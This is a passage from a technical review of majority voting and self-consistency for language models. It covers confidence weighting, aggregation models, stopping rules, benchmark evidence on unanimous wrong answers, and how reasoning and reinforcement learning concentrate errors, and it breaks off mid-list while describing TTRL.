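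Bahuguna tried to get some of this gain without an answer key by using an agreement gate, which draws eight samples and returns their plurality answer if it has at least six votes. Otherwise, the gate takes a vote over 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within 0.2 points of always using 64 samples, and none of 22 settings did meaningfully better. The gate has little room to improve on the larger vote because an answer with six of eight votes will usually win among 64 samples too. High agreement was also a poor sign of correctness. When the leading answer had at least 75% of the votes, it was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, and Llama was more accurate at lower agreement.

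The entropy gate measures the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one token is much more likely than the others. If the average entropy over four samples is below a threshold, the gate returns the most common answer among them. Otherwise, it takes a vote over 64 samples. On the 151 held-out questions, its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the full vote for both models.

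The first version of the paper attributed both failures to confidence not tracking correctness, but Bahuguna has since withdrawn that explanation. The entropy gate averaged entropy over all of the roughly 600 tokens in each response, only one of which gives the answer, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

Bahuguna then measured Qwen's confidence at the answer token by comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most probable option. Even in samples that differed from the plurality answer, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the next option. Across all questions, correct samples were slightly more likely than wrong ones to show a wide margin, but there was no detectable difference between correct and wrong samples for the same question. The margin is therefore little help in voting, which compares samples for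 the same question.

It is still unclear why agreement fails. Althoubi attributes the failure to reasoning, which makes a model's errors more alike, but agreement also failed with Bahuguna's two models, which have no reasoning mode.

In the latest version of the paper, Bahuguna also withdraws three results about a method for estimating the best number of samples. When he repeated that comparison with 20 random seeds, the three results held for 8, 14 and 14 seeds, but a preset rule required 16. A planned repeat of the answer-token test on another model failed because 29% of the responses hit the token limit. Bahuguna did not score the responses because those that finished would not have been a fair sample.

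### Weighting votes by confidence

Confidence-weighted voting gives each sample $i$ a weight $c_i$ and returns the answer with the largest total:

$$V(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} c_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

Plain voting gives every sample a weight of 1. In weighted voting, three samples can outvote five only if their average weight is more than 5/3 times that of the five. A score can be quite good at separating easy questions from hard ones and still vary too little among samples for the same question to change the result.

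Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight open models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. Six methods each used one signal, such as token entropy, response length or the number of hedging words, and the seventh combined all six. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, dataset and model was significantly better than plain voting. Before correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

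Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. On the largest benchmark, with 500 problems, the average gain from weighting was 0.15 percentage points. The result does not rule out a benefit that small, but it would hardly justify the extra effort.

A weighting scheme could also favour wrong answers if it is tuned with reasoning turned off and used with reasoning on, or the reverse. In Althoubi's combined method, a high probability for the answer token counted in favour of an answer when Qwen3-8B had reasoning off and against it when reasoning was on.

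### Discarding the least confident responses

A method can also use confidence to decide which samples vote at all, which Althoubi did not test. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced the best-known version, DeepConf. At each position in a response, it takes the $k$ most probable tokens and computes

$$C = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P(j)$$

The score is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the other candidates then have very low log-probabilities. DeepConf averages the score over part of the response, for example the last 2,048 tokens, so that a long stretch of routine text does not hide low confidence at the end. It then keeps the most confident 10% of the responses, or about 51 out of 512, and takes a weighted vote among them.

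The table gives accuracy in per cent on two mathematics contests, AIME and HMMT. The weighted vote without filtering uses confidence averaged over the whole response.

| Model and contest | Plain vote | Weighted vote | Top 10% only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 62.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
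| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

These results fit Althoubi's. Across all 14 pairs of model and benchmark, weighting alone never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Keeping the top 10% improved on the plain vote in 11 pairs and did worse in three. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to confident wrong responses and suggest keeping 90% as a safer setting, though that loses most of the benefit. The contests are also small. HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so even the 14-point gain is about four problems.

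The method may need many responses per question. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) retested DeepConf-style scores with 128 responses per question, so the 10% filter kept about 13 for the vote. The scores barely changed the vote's outcome except under that filter, which worked less well than in the original study. The paper attributes this to having fewer responses.

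### Models that read all the samples

Counting and weighting do not use the content of the responses. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model, AggLM, to read eight solutions, correct or combine them, and write a final one. Unlike a vote, AggLM can return an answer that none of the eight gave.

They started from Qwen3-1.7B and used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In most sets of eight solutions, the most common answer was already correct, so training on all of them would mainly have taught the model to choose the most common answer. They therefore kept every set in which that answer was wrong and added half as many in which it was right. Training without the added sets worked much worse.

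| Solutions from | Contest | One sample | Plurality | AggLM | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | 35.7 | 45.9 | 50.0 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2025 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2025 | 69.3 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2025 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 65.5 |

In these four rows, AggLM closed between a fifth and a half of the gap between plurality accuracy and pass@8. It gained most where the largest cluster was small and roughly matched the vote where it was large. Without this training, the same model with only a prompt did worse than plain voting on AIME 2025 with either set of solutions. Reward models, which score each solution separately, also mostly did worse than plain voting on solutions written in reasoning mode, even with 72 billion parameters.

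Methods that need less computation gain less. Marina and colleagues trained a small ranking model on five features of each cluster, including its share of the votes and how similar its reasoning chains are. With 99 samples, accuracy on PopQA, a set of factual questions, rose by about two percentage points (6.8% in relative terms). Rankers trained on factual questions did much worse on mathematics. The aggregation rule in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) needs no training, and it gained 1.5 points over a vote of 16 samples on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. On questions the paper classes as non-trivial, the rule corrected 366 wrong votes and overturned 185 right ones.

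Overlap in reasoning does not reliably identify the correct answer by itself. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) scores an answer by how many responses share the steps behind it, and it overturns only close votes. The responses it switched to overlapped more with one another than the ones it rejected, both when the switch corrected the vote and when it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The method also tended to replace a correct "uncertain" with a definite answer.

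### Running rival programs on an input that separates them

When sampled programs disagree, a person can sometimes choose between them by deciding what the program should return for a particular input. In the earlier example of the most frequent element, suppose the user had asked for the smallest value in a tie. On the input [3, 1, 1, 3], the six programs that would win the vote return 3 and the other four return 1. Anyone who reads the request can see that 1 is right without inspecting the code.

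*S\** (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) automates this step. It clusters the programs by their outputs on generated inputs. For each pair of clusters, it takes one program from each and prompts a language model for inputs on which the two should differ. It then runs both programs on those inputs and gives the outputs to the model, which chooses the better program. The answer comes from the cluster that wins the most comparisons, so larger clusters have no advantage. The model also doesn't have to predict what a program will output, which it often gets wrong.

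The headline results combine this selection with two rounds of debugging, so they do not show how much the selection contributes. A separate test on LiveCodeBench compared selection methods on eight programs per problem:

| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | GPT-4o mini | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random program that passes the example tests | 42.3 | 54.6 | 54.1 | 64.3 |
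| Most generated tests passed | 42.3 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Model compares the code | 42.3 | 55.5 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Separating inputs | 44.5 | 58.3 | 57.3 | 69.7 |

Separating inputs did best for every model, though for one model the lead over generated tests was only half a point. The paper concludes that generated tests are no better than a random choice, citing an average of 53.1%, but its own results for the four models average 55.3%. The comparison omits plain plurality voting, so it does not show how much the method improves on it.

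This approach works only if the request settles the question. If the user never mentioned ties, the model's choice between 3 and 1 is a guess, and asking the user is better.

### Stopping once the vote is clear

Agreement is more dependable as a way to save samples. Adaptive-Consistency, a method from 2023, checks the vote after each sample. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes it, the method looks only at the vote counts $v_1$ and $v_2$ of the two leading answers. It starts by treating every possible split between them as equally likely, which gives the leader's true share $\theta$ a Beta distribution after the votes:

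$$\theta \sim \text{Beta}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1)$$

Sampling stops when the probability that $\theta$ exceeds one half passes a threshold. If the threshold is 95%, four matching samples are enough, but with one dissenting vote the leader needs six votes. The 47-to-42 split between King and Koontz gives a probability of only 70%, so sampling would continue.

Stopping rules can save a lot of computation. Bahuguna's agreement gate did not raise accuracy, but it matched the 64-sample vote almost exactly with an average of 40 samples for Qwen and 46 for Llama. One version of DeepConf abandons a response when its confidence drops too low and stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On the contest problems, its more aggressive setting used 44% to 85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 responses, and its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher.

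The Beta rule gives no guarantee that holds if the vote is checked after every sample. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a rule that does, with at most a 5% chance of stopping on an answer other than the model's most likely one. But even if every answer matches, this rule cannot stop before the 53rd sample, so it never stops early within the study's budget of 20 samples per question.

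These rules, with or without a guarantee, estimate which answer the model is most likely to give. On a trap question like those in the earlier example, where each sample gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.95, the first four samples all give it 81% of the time. When they do, the Beta rule stops sampling and returns the wrong answer.

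## How often unanimous answers are wrong

Across several studies, when all of a model's sampled answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong about 2% to 79% of the time, depending on the model and the questions.

### High agreement on hard questions

Ding studied GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, none of which is a reasoning model. The study used 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1.0, on GPQA Diamond and AIME. The table shows the GPQA results, with 80% agreement as the threshold. Three separate teams tested mini with a plain prompt, so that row gives ranges.

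| Model and prompt | Plurality answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| nano, plain | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| mini, plain | 51–52% | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| mini, asked to reason step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, plain | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's plurality answers were wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time (95% confidence interval 40% to 56%) when at least 80% of the samples agreed, so requiring that much agreement hardly lowered the error rate. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the table implies that answers below the 80% threshold were wrong about 65% of the time.

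Ding also reports Spearman's rank correlation between agreement and correctness, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and closer to 1 the more reliably they rise together. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, from 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA to 0.59 for mini on AIME. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed these samples and found an AUROC for agreement between 0.61 and 0.85.

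GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than mini's but weren't right more often. Ding found the same pattern when repeating the comparison on dated snapshots, with 20 samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Both models got 48% right, but GPT-4.1 reached the agreement threshold on 81% of the questions and mini on 63%. This is a problem for systems that send low-agreement questions to a larger model. In Ding's simulation, such a system got at most 36% of the GPQA questions right, compared with 40% for mini alone.

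A small check on three Claude models, with ten samples per question on 48 GPQA questions, gave a similar result. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Among answers that reached 80% agreement, the error rate was 20% for Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Haiku 4.5. Ding could not control the temperature, and with so few questions, the gap between Opus and Sonnet is only a few answers.

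### Full unanimity on exam questions

An 80% threshold lets through some answers on which the samples disagree, but Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, counted only unanimous votes. They used a published medical question-answering system that takes eight candidate answers from the same model, here Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight agreed in the first round on 59% of the questions, and 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. The error rate among unanimous answers was 17.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro, 22.3% on MedMCQA, another exam set, and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions on which the system does little better than guessing.

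With HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model of about the same size, the rate on MedQA was only 6.2%.

These figures cover the first round, before the candidates have seen one another's answers. If they disagree, the system retrieves medical documents, shows the candidates the earlier answers, and asks again, for up to eight rounds. Its prompt also tells the candidates to aim for "lower entropy", which pushes them to agree. Unanimous answers reached this way are much less reliable. On MedQA, the error rate was 13.4% for questions settled in the first round and 58.2% for those settled in the fourth. By the end, nearly every question has a unanimous answer, so final agreement separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.512). The study's main proposal is to test unanimous answers after the vote by presenting evidence against them.

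All of these models are small or have since been surpassed, but newer ones also make unanimous errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six general language models from late 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as a comparison for Jev, a commercial model built to choose among listed options. Each model answered 1,700 multiple-choice questions eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Of these questions, 1,200 came from the graduate-level set SuperGPQA and 500 from LEXam, a set of law exams.

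When a model chose the same option all eight times, it was wrong in 17.8% to 21.5% of cases, depending on the model. Single answers were wrong more often, about 28% to 44% of the time. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have changed both error rates.

### Why the rates differ so much

The 13.4% and the 79.0% come from the same model and the same eight-way vote. Splitting each benchmark's unanimous answers into right and wrong ones, as a share of all its questions, shows where the difference comes from:

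| Benchmark | Unanimous | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong | Error rate among unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 51% | 8% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 49% | 10% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 43% | 12% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 6% | 23% | 79.0% |

Between MedQA and MedXpertQA, unanimous wrong answers become about three times as common, while unanimous right answers become about one-eighth as common. The second change matters more, because even if unanimous wrong answers had stayed at 8% of questions, the loss of right ones would have raised the error rate among unanimous answers to about 56%. Unanimity is therefore less reliable on harder questions even if the model is no more prone to repeat a mistake, because it agrees on the right answer less often. An error rate measured on routine questions is a poor guide to the error rate on hard ones, where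 people most want a second check.

The answer format also matters, because wrong answers can vary more on AIME than on GPQA, which has four options per question. GPT-4.1's average agreement was 89% on GPQA and 46% on AIME, where only 17% of its plurality answers were right. Ding found that wrong answers on AIME were often scattered or unreadable, and agreement tracked correctness better on AIME than on GPQA in all six comparisons. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and difficulty, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

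The third factor is how many answers the filter rejects. Suppose a share $s$ of answers passes an agreement threshold, and a share $e$ of all answers is wrong. Even if every rejected answer is wrong, the error rate among those that pass is at least

$$\frac{e-(1-s)}{s}$$

For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, with $e = 0.52$ and $s = 0.77$, any filter that accepts 77% of the answers must have an error rate of at least 38% among those it accepts. The measured rate was 48%, well above that limit. For Opus 4.7, with $e = 0.42$ and $s = 0.88$, the limit is 34% and the measured rate was 36%. Agreement was close to the best possible filter for Opus at that threshold, and the error rate was high mainly because the filter rejected so few answers.

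Rejecting more answers does not guarantee a low error rate either. On MedXpertQA, requiring unanimity rejected 71% of the answers, but most of the remaining answers were wrong.

### Repeated runs, option order and faulty answer keys

Many of the errors that samples agree on clearly remain when the question is asked again with a reworded prompt. In Ding's data, on average 2.5 people sampled each question under the same condition, each with their own prompt. Ding calls a question confidently wrong in a run if agreement is at least 80% and no more than 30% of the samples are right. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 28% of the questions were confidently wrong for everyone who ran them, and 50% for at least one person. "Everyone" often means only two or three people, and they were students on the same course who may have shared code. On two questions whose listed answer was B, every run returned C, across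 several models and prompts.

Some of the agreement may be unrelated to the content of the options. For instance, a tendency to avoid the last option would affect every sample. To check for this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 with each letter as the correct answer, and drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders.

Mini's plurality accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the answer options were shuffled, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The plurality answer kept the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models chose D about 15% to 16% of the time in both the original and the shuffled orders, compared with 25% for an even spread.

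Newer models are still sensitive to the order of the options, some much more than others. When Song and colleagues reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol changed its choice on 170 of the 1,700 questions and GLM-5.3-Flash on 620. Some of these changes would have happened anyway on a second attempt. The changes barely affected average accuracy. GPT-6.1-sol went from right to wrong on 56 questions, from wrong to right on 62, and from one wrong option to another on 52.

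The unanimous answers stayed the same across eight orderings of the options, so a habit of picking the first or last option cannot explain their error rate of roughly 20%. A preference for particular labels could still explain some of the errors, because each option kept its label when it moved.

Some answers are recorded as wrong because of a flaw in the question, the key or the grading. Ding found that a minority of the GPQA questions appeared ambiguous or mislabelled, including one that the models consistently answered differently from the key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined all six GPQA questions on which a panel of four different models unanimously gave an answer that was marked wrong. Two of the answers were right and differed from the key only in form, such as "1, 2, and 4" for "1, 2, 4". In a third, the models gave an energy per mole where the key gave the same quantity per gram.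 Faulty keys affect the error rate of unanimous answers more than the ordinary error rate, because when a model reliably reaches the right answer, its samples all agree and are all marked wrong. Faulty keys could account for much of a unanimous error rate of 2% or 3%, but they can't plausibly explain one of 48% or 79%.

### Self-consistent errors in larger models

Tan and colleagues examined whether these errors disappear as models grow. They tested nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on short factual questions from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (science). They then counted self-consistent errors, in which all 15 sampled answers and the greedy answer share the same wrong meaning.

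Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in the larger models, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Any method that looks for disagreement would therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern, because a better model would give the true answer more consistently and be marked wrong each time. Tan and colleagues suggest that the cause could be misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they did not test either explanation. The models they studied date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

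They also tested whether existing methods could detect the errors. For each of four models, they paired correct answers with an equal number of errors, using self-consistent errors in one set and varying errors in the other. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones, mostly at or below chance.

That failure follows almost directly from the definition, since a self-consistent error always has zero semantic entropy. It therefore looks as trustworthy as a unanimous right answer and more trustworthy than a right answer that varies at all. If some right answers vary, we should expect an AUROC below 0.5.

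Methods that don't count answers did better. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.75 to 0.86 when its training and test questions came from the same set. The classifier still did worse on self-consistent errors than on varying ones for every model and dataset.

### Easy questions and the newest models

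Even the low error rate we might expect on easy questions matters, because people check those answers least. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026, measured how consistently 18 current models answer such questions. It has 544 prompts, more than half of them with an image. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people without tools attempted one prompt from each group of four related prompts and were right 90.8% of the time.

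The researchers sampled each prompt six times and used the results to estimate the chance that all of four samples would be right (pass^4) or at least one (pass@4). They did not record whether wrong answers matched, so the benchmark gives no direct rate of unanimous errors. It does set an upper limit. Four samples can agree on a wrong answer only if none of the four is right, so the share of unanimous answers that are wrong is at most

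$$\frac{1-\text{pass@4}}{(1-\text{pass@4})+\text{pass}^4}$$

| Model, at highest effort tested | One sample right | All four right | None of four right | Upper limit on unanimous errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
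| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 76.3% | 10.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 16.4% | 23.8% |

Unanimity is therefore much more reliable here than on the exam questions, at least for the strongest models. The more the wrong answers differ from one another, the further the true rates fall below these limits. The failures also include refusals, which nobody would mistake for answers and which make up 1.6% of Opus 5.5's samples.

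Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so the rates on everyday requests are probably lower still. Faulty answer keys seem to explain few of the wrong answers, since a check with another model flagged only 3% of them as possibly right. Errors in reading images accounted for about 73%.

A model that consistently failed one prompt usually still had the skill it tested. The benchmark groups its prompts into 136 families of four, which vary the names, layout or other details of the same task. When one of the twelve best models made mistakes in a family, they were usually all on one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six samples. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 wrong samples out of 108, while the other three prompts had only 11 between them. These small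 differences add up when every answer has to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra had a 92.4% chance of getting all 16 samples in a family right, compared with 63.0% for Opus 5.5.

Extra reasoning had the clearest effect on GPT-6.2 Astra. Its four samples included both right and wrong answers on 7.2% of the prompts at low effort and 0.4% at the highest effort. Longer reasoning therefore removed nearly all the cases in which disagreement could have alerted a user to a possible error, but the share of prompts with no right answer stayed at 2.1%. Other models improved on both measures. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share of prompts with both right and wrong answers fell from 15.0% to 5.3%, and the share with no right answer fell from 13.6% to 5.5%.

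## Why reasoning models agree on their mistakes

Reasoning models may repeat their mistakes because of the chain of reasoning, a lasting bias toward one wrong answer, or the training that produced the model. Comparing reasoning models with other models can't separate these causes, because the models also differ in size, training data and design.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

A cleaner test compares the same model with reasoning on and off. Bahuguna tried to turn off reasoning in a hosted model, but the provider accepted the setting and ignored it. Althoubi avoided this problem by running two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with the reasoning flag on and then off, keeping the weights, sampler settings and grader the same. Each version answered 1,171 problems from MATH-500, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and two sets of contest mathematics, AIME and AMC, eight times each. With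 the flag off, the models still wrote out some working, using about 1,400 tokens per problem instead of 6,300.

To measure how alike the wrong answers were, Althoubi used the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong samples drawn for the same question give the same wrong answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

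Suppose the right answer is 12 and five of eight samples are wrong. If the wrong answers are 15, 15, 9, 9 and 6, then 4 of the 20 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, so $C$ is 0.2. If they are 15 four times and 9 once, 12 pairs match and $C$ is 0.6. The earlier example of pass@k and plurality voting used these same two sets of votes, and the plurality answer was right in the first set and wrong in the second.

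The table shows the average index over the problems that had at least two wrong samples.

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning turned on. If reasoning made no difference and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a one in a thousand chance of all ten showing an increase. The comparisons are not fully independent, however, and four of the ten confidence intervals include zero, so the evidence comes from the consistent direction of the results rather than from any single comparison.

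Reasoning also changes which problems enter the average. On MATH-500, the 8B model gave at least two wrong answers to 117 problems with reasoning off and to 25 with it on, and those 25 may be problems that tend to produce one particular mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that got at least two wrong answers in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the median rise was 0.12, compared with 0.13 before.

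This design rules out differences in model size, model family and training data. Althoubi argues that it also rules out a preference for certain option positions, since that would be a property of the weights and the prompt. This is less certain, because a long chain could strengthen such a preference. But the index also rose on the three mathematics sets, which have no answer options.

The result covers two sizes of one open model. Althoubi also compared four reasoning versions with four non-reasoning versions, adding models from the Olmo and Gemma families. All four reasoning versions had a higher index on MATH-500, but on each of the two multiple-choice sets, the non-reasoning version had the higher index in 2 of the 16 pairings. Eight samples are also too few to show whether a model gives its wrong answer to a question 90% or 99% of the time, so they don't show whether requiring more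 samples to agree would filter that answer out. The effect also may not keep growing with longer chains of reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues (2025), cited by Althoubi, found that forcing a model to reason past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate.

### Fewer random slips

Althoubi measured the effect of reasoning on wrong answers but did not establish its cause. One simple explanation is that reasoning corrects random slips more readily than misconceptions. In this invented example, one wrong answer is tempting, and the slips are so scattered that no two of them match:

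| Reasoning | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer | Scattered slips | Collision index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.14 |
| On | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.56 |

The collision index quadruples even though the tempting answer is no more common than before, and a vote now gives the right answer instead of the wrong one. This effect occurs within a single problem, so comparing only the problems that both modes get wrong would not remove it. A higher collision index therefore doesn't by itself mean more unanimous errors. Althoubi planned to count the problems on which all samples were wrong, but withdrew that measure because it depends on how much room a model has left to improve.

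Reasoning also reduces the number of problems on which the distribution of wrong answers matters. If more than half of the samples are right, the vote is right however the wrong answers are distributed. Althoubi calls problems with fewer than half of the samples right the "danger zone". On average, 36.9% of problems fell in this zone with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on, a 2.7-fold reduction. The share fell in all ten comparisons, from 1.4-fold on GPQA Diamond to 6.5-fold on AMC. These figures include problems that no sample got right, where voting could not help.

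On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of taking one raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning versions and by 3.5 points for the versions without reasoning. The reasoning versions gained less because they had fewer errors to remove; voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16% of the errors with reasoning and 9% without.

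Concentrated errors probably make the vote somewhat less accurate when only a minority of samples are right. In those cases, the vote still returned the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning versions and 14.4% for the others, though a gap of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. For the 8B model, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other benchmarks combined. The 32B model showed similar drops, but the pattern held on only three of the five benchmarks individually.

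### A fixed preference for one wrong answer

Separate samples cannot influence one another, so they can agree on a mistake only if the model is already likely to make it. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, fixed preferences for particular answers reproduced essentially all of the agreement on wrong answers for five open models and most of it for GPT-4.1.

Another simulation matched the model's accuracy on each question but spread the errors evenly over the wrong answers. For GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, it reproduced only 34% to 55% of the agreement seen when the vote was wrong. Most agreement on wrong answers therefore occurs because the models give some wrong answers more often than others, not because there are few possible wrong answers.

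Differences between prompts could account for the rest of GPT-4.1's agreement. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer in 90% of samples with one person's prompt, but splits evenly between that answer and the right one with two other people's prompts. A simulation based on the runs with those two prompts would predict about 56% agreement when the vote among 50 samples is wrong, compared with 90% in the run with the first prompt. The difference would look like extra dependence among the samples even though they were independent.

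The simulation that let preferences vary between runs produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the agreement observed on AIME, so such variation may not be the right explanation.

Accuracy alone doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 differs from the open models. Qwen3.5-122B got 22% of its AIME samples right, within the 12% to 38% range of the GPT-4.1 models, and a fixed preference reproduced all of its wrong agreement. The difference may come from the sampling procedure instead of the models. Zhang and colleagues sampled every open model in four runs of 32 votes at a temperature of 0.7, and they would need to run GPT-4.1 the same way to separate the two effects. The analysis also doesn't explain how each model acquired its preference.

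### How reinforcement learning narrows reasoning

Training is one possible source of these preferences. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples a group of responses to a problem, and a checker gives each response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then updates the weights to make the rewarded responses more likely.

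The checker rewards any method that reaches the right answer, but the update can still favour the most common one. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, describe training on a single problem by the change in the score $z_i$ that determines the probability $p_i$ of each option. In the standard form of the update, the expected change is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

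where $R_i$ is the reward for option $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. Suppose two correct methods start with probabilities of 30% and 10%. Both earn a reward of 1, but the score of the more common method grows three times as fast, so the model comes to favour it more and more. Another form of the update, the natural policy gradient, leaves out the factor $p_i$ and would keep the ratio between the two methods fixed.

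In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this narrowing in real models. They compared models trained on solutions from stronger models with the same models after further reinforcement learning. From each of 200 partial solutions to AIME problems, they sampled 128 continuations and had a language model group them by meaning. After reinforcement learning, the largest group's share rose by 3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and 7 points for Gemma-3-12B, while the average number of groups fell by about 2 and 8, respectively.

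Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of 500 mazes before reinforcement learning and 13.0% after it. But when the software blocked moves into walls, the earlier version solved 62.6% and the later one 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid many illegal moves, but had also made it try fewer of the legal routes.

The narrower model recovered from mistakes at least as well as before. Its average probability of turning back at dead ends rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. Reinforcement learning also made all four of the tested mathematics models better at reaching the right answer after the researchers inserted an irrelevant step into a solution.

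Researchers disagree about what such narrowing means, and Saha and colleagues summarise the dispute. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning reduces the benefit of extra attempts and does not teach models new ways of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues (2026) replied that a lower success rate over many attempts need not mean less diverse reasoning. They compared the problem to overtraining and proposed giving more weight to problems that the model seldom solves. Wen and colleagues (2026) graded the intermediate steps as well as the answers, and found that reinforcement learning made valid reasoning more common. The maze results support part of each position, since the model made fewer illegal moves but explored fewer routes.

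None of this directly shows that reinforcement learning makes wrong final answers match. Saha and colleagues took their partial solutions from correct responses and did not compare the wrong answers that followed. Althoubi compared wrong answers, but both modes of a Qwen3 model share the same training, so that experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing a longer chain of thought.

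### Training on the majority answer

Ordinary training of this kind needs an answer key or another reliable check. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the method can train a model on the very questions it has to answer:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question.
2. Take the plurality answer as the label.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
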